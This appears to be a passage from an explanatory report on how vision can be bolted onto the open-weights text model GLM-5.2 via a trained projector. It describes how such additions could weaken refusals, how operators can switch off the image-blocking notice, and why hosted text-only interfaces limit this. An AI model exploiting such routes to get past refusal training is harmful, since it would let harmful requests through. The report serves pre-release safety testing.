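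Training the projector to encourage refusals would be a weak safeguard. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues point out that any behaviour a projector adds works like an instruction in the prompt, so a stronger instruction can override it. Whoever adds the projector can also skip this training.

Researchers could fill this gap with a fairly small experiment on the published version of GLM-5.2 with vision. They could give it the same harmful and harmless requests as typed text, as typed text with a blank image, and as pictures of the text. Comparing the first two would show whether adding an image changes how readily the model refuses, and comparing the first and third would show whether it still refuses requests it has to read from a picture.

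### Public weights and hosted models

A user of a hosted model sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back. NVIDIA, for example, lists a version of GLM-5.2 whose only input is a string of text. The server looks up the embedding for each token, so the user can't insert a projector's output unless the service also accepts embeddings. The user can't train a projector through the text interface either, because training requires backpropagation through the model's weights.

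A user also couldn't get around this by replacing each visual token with the most similar word. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues compared GLM-5.2's visual tokens with every embedding in its vocabulary, on a similarity scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The best match averaged 0.059, barely above the 0.057 for random lists of numbers, so this conversion would destroy nearly all the information in the visual tokens. Someone outside the company would therefore have to rely on a relay that describes the image, unless they stole the weights.

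Whoever runs a model with public weights controls its interface. GLM-5.2's standard software replaces an attached image with a notice that the model can't see images, but the operator can turn this off with a setting, as *GLM-5.2-VL (vLLM edition)* explains. An operator can also add vision and host the altered model for others. Users of that service would only have to upload a picture, without needing special hardware or knowledge of projectors.

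The original developer cannot reverse this by updating its product, because other people already have copies of the weights. GLM-5.2's licence permits modification. A stricter licence could give the developer grounds to sue, but it would not physically prevent anyone from training a projector.

Before publishing a text-only model, however, a developer can find out what others could add to it. The developer could connect the model to a good public encoder, train a projector and repeat its safety tests with images. Judging by the reported computing time, this would take very little computation compared with training a model of GLM-5.2's size. The tests could underestimate the risks, since others may later find a better encoder or train the projector for a particular task. But they would be a better guide to the risks of publishing the weights than tests that assume the model will never receive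 an image.
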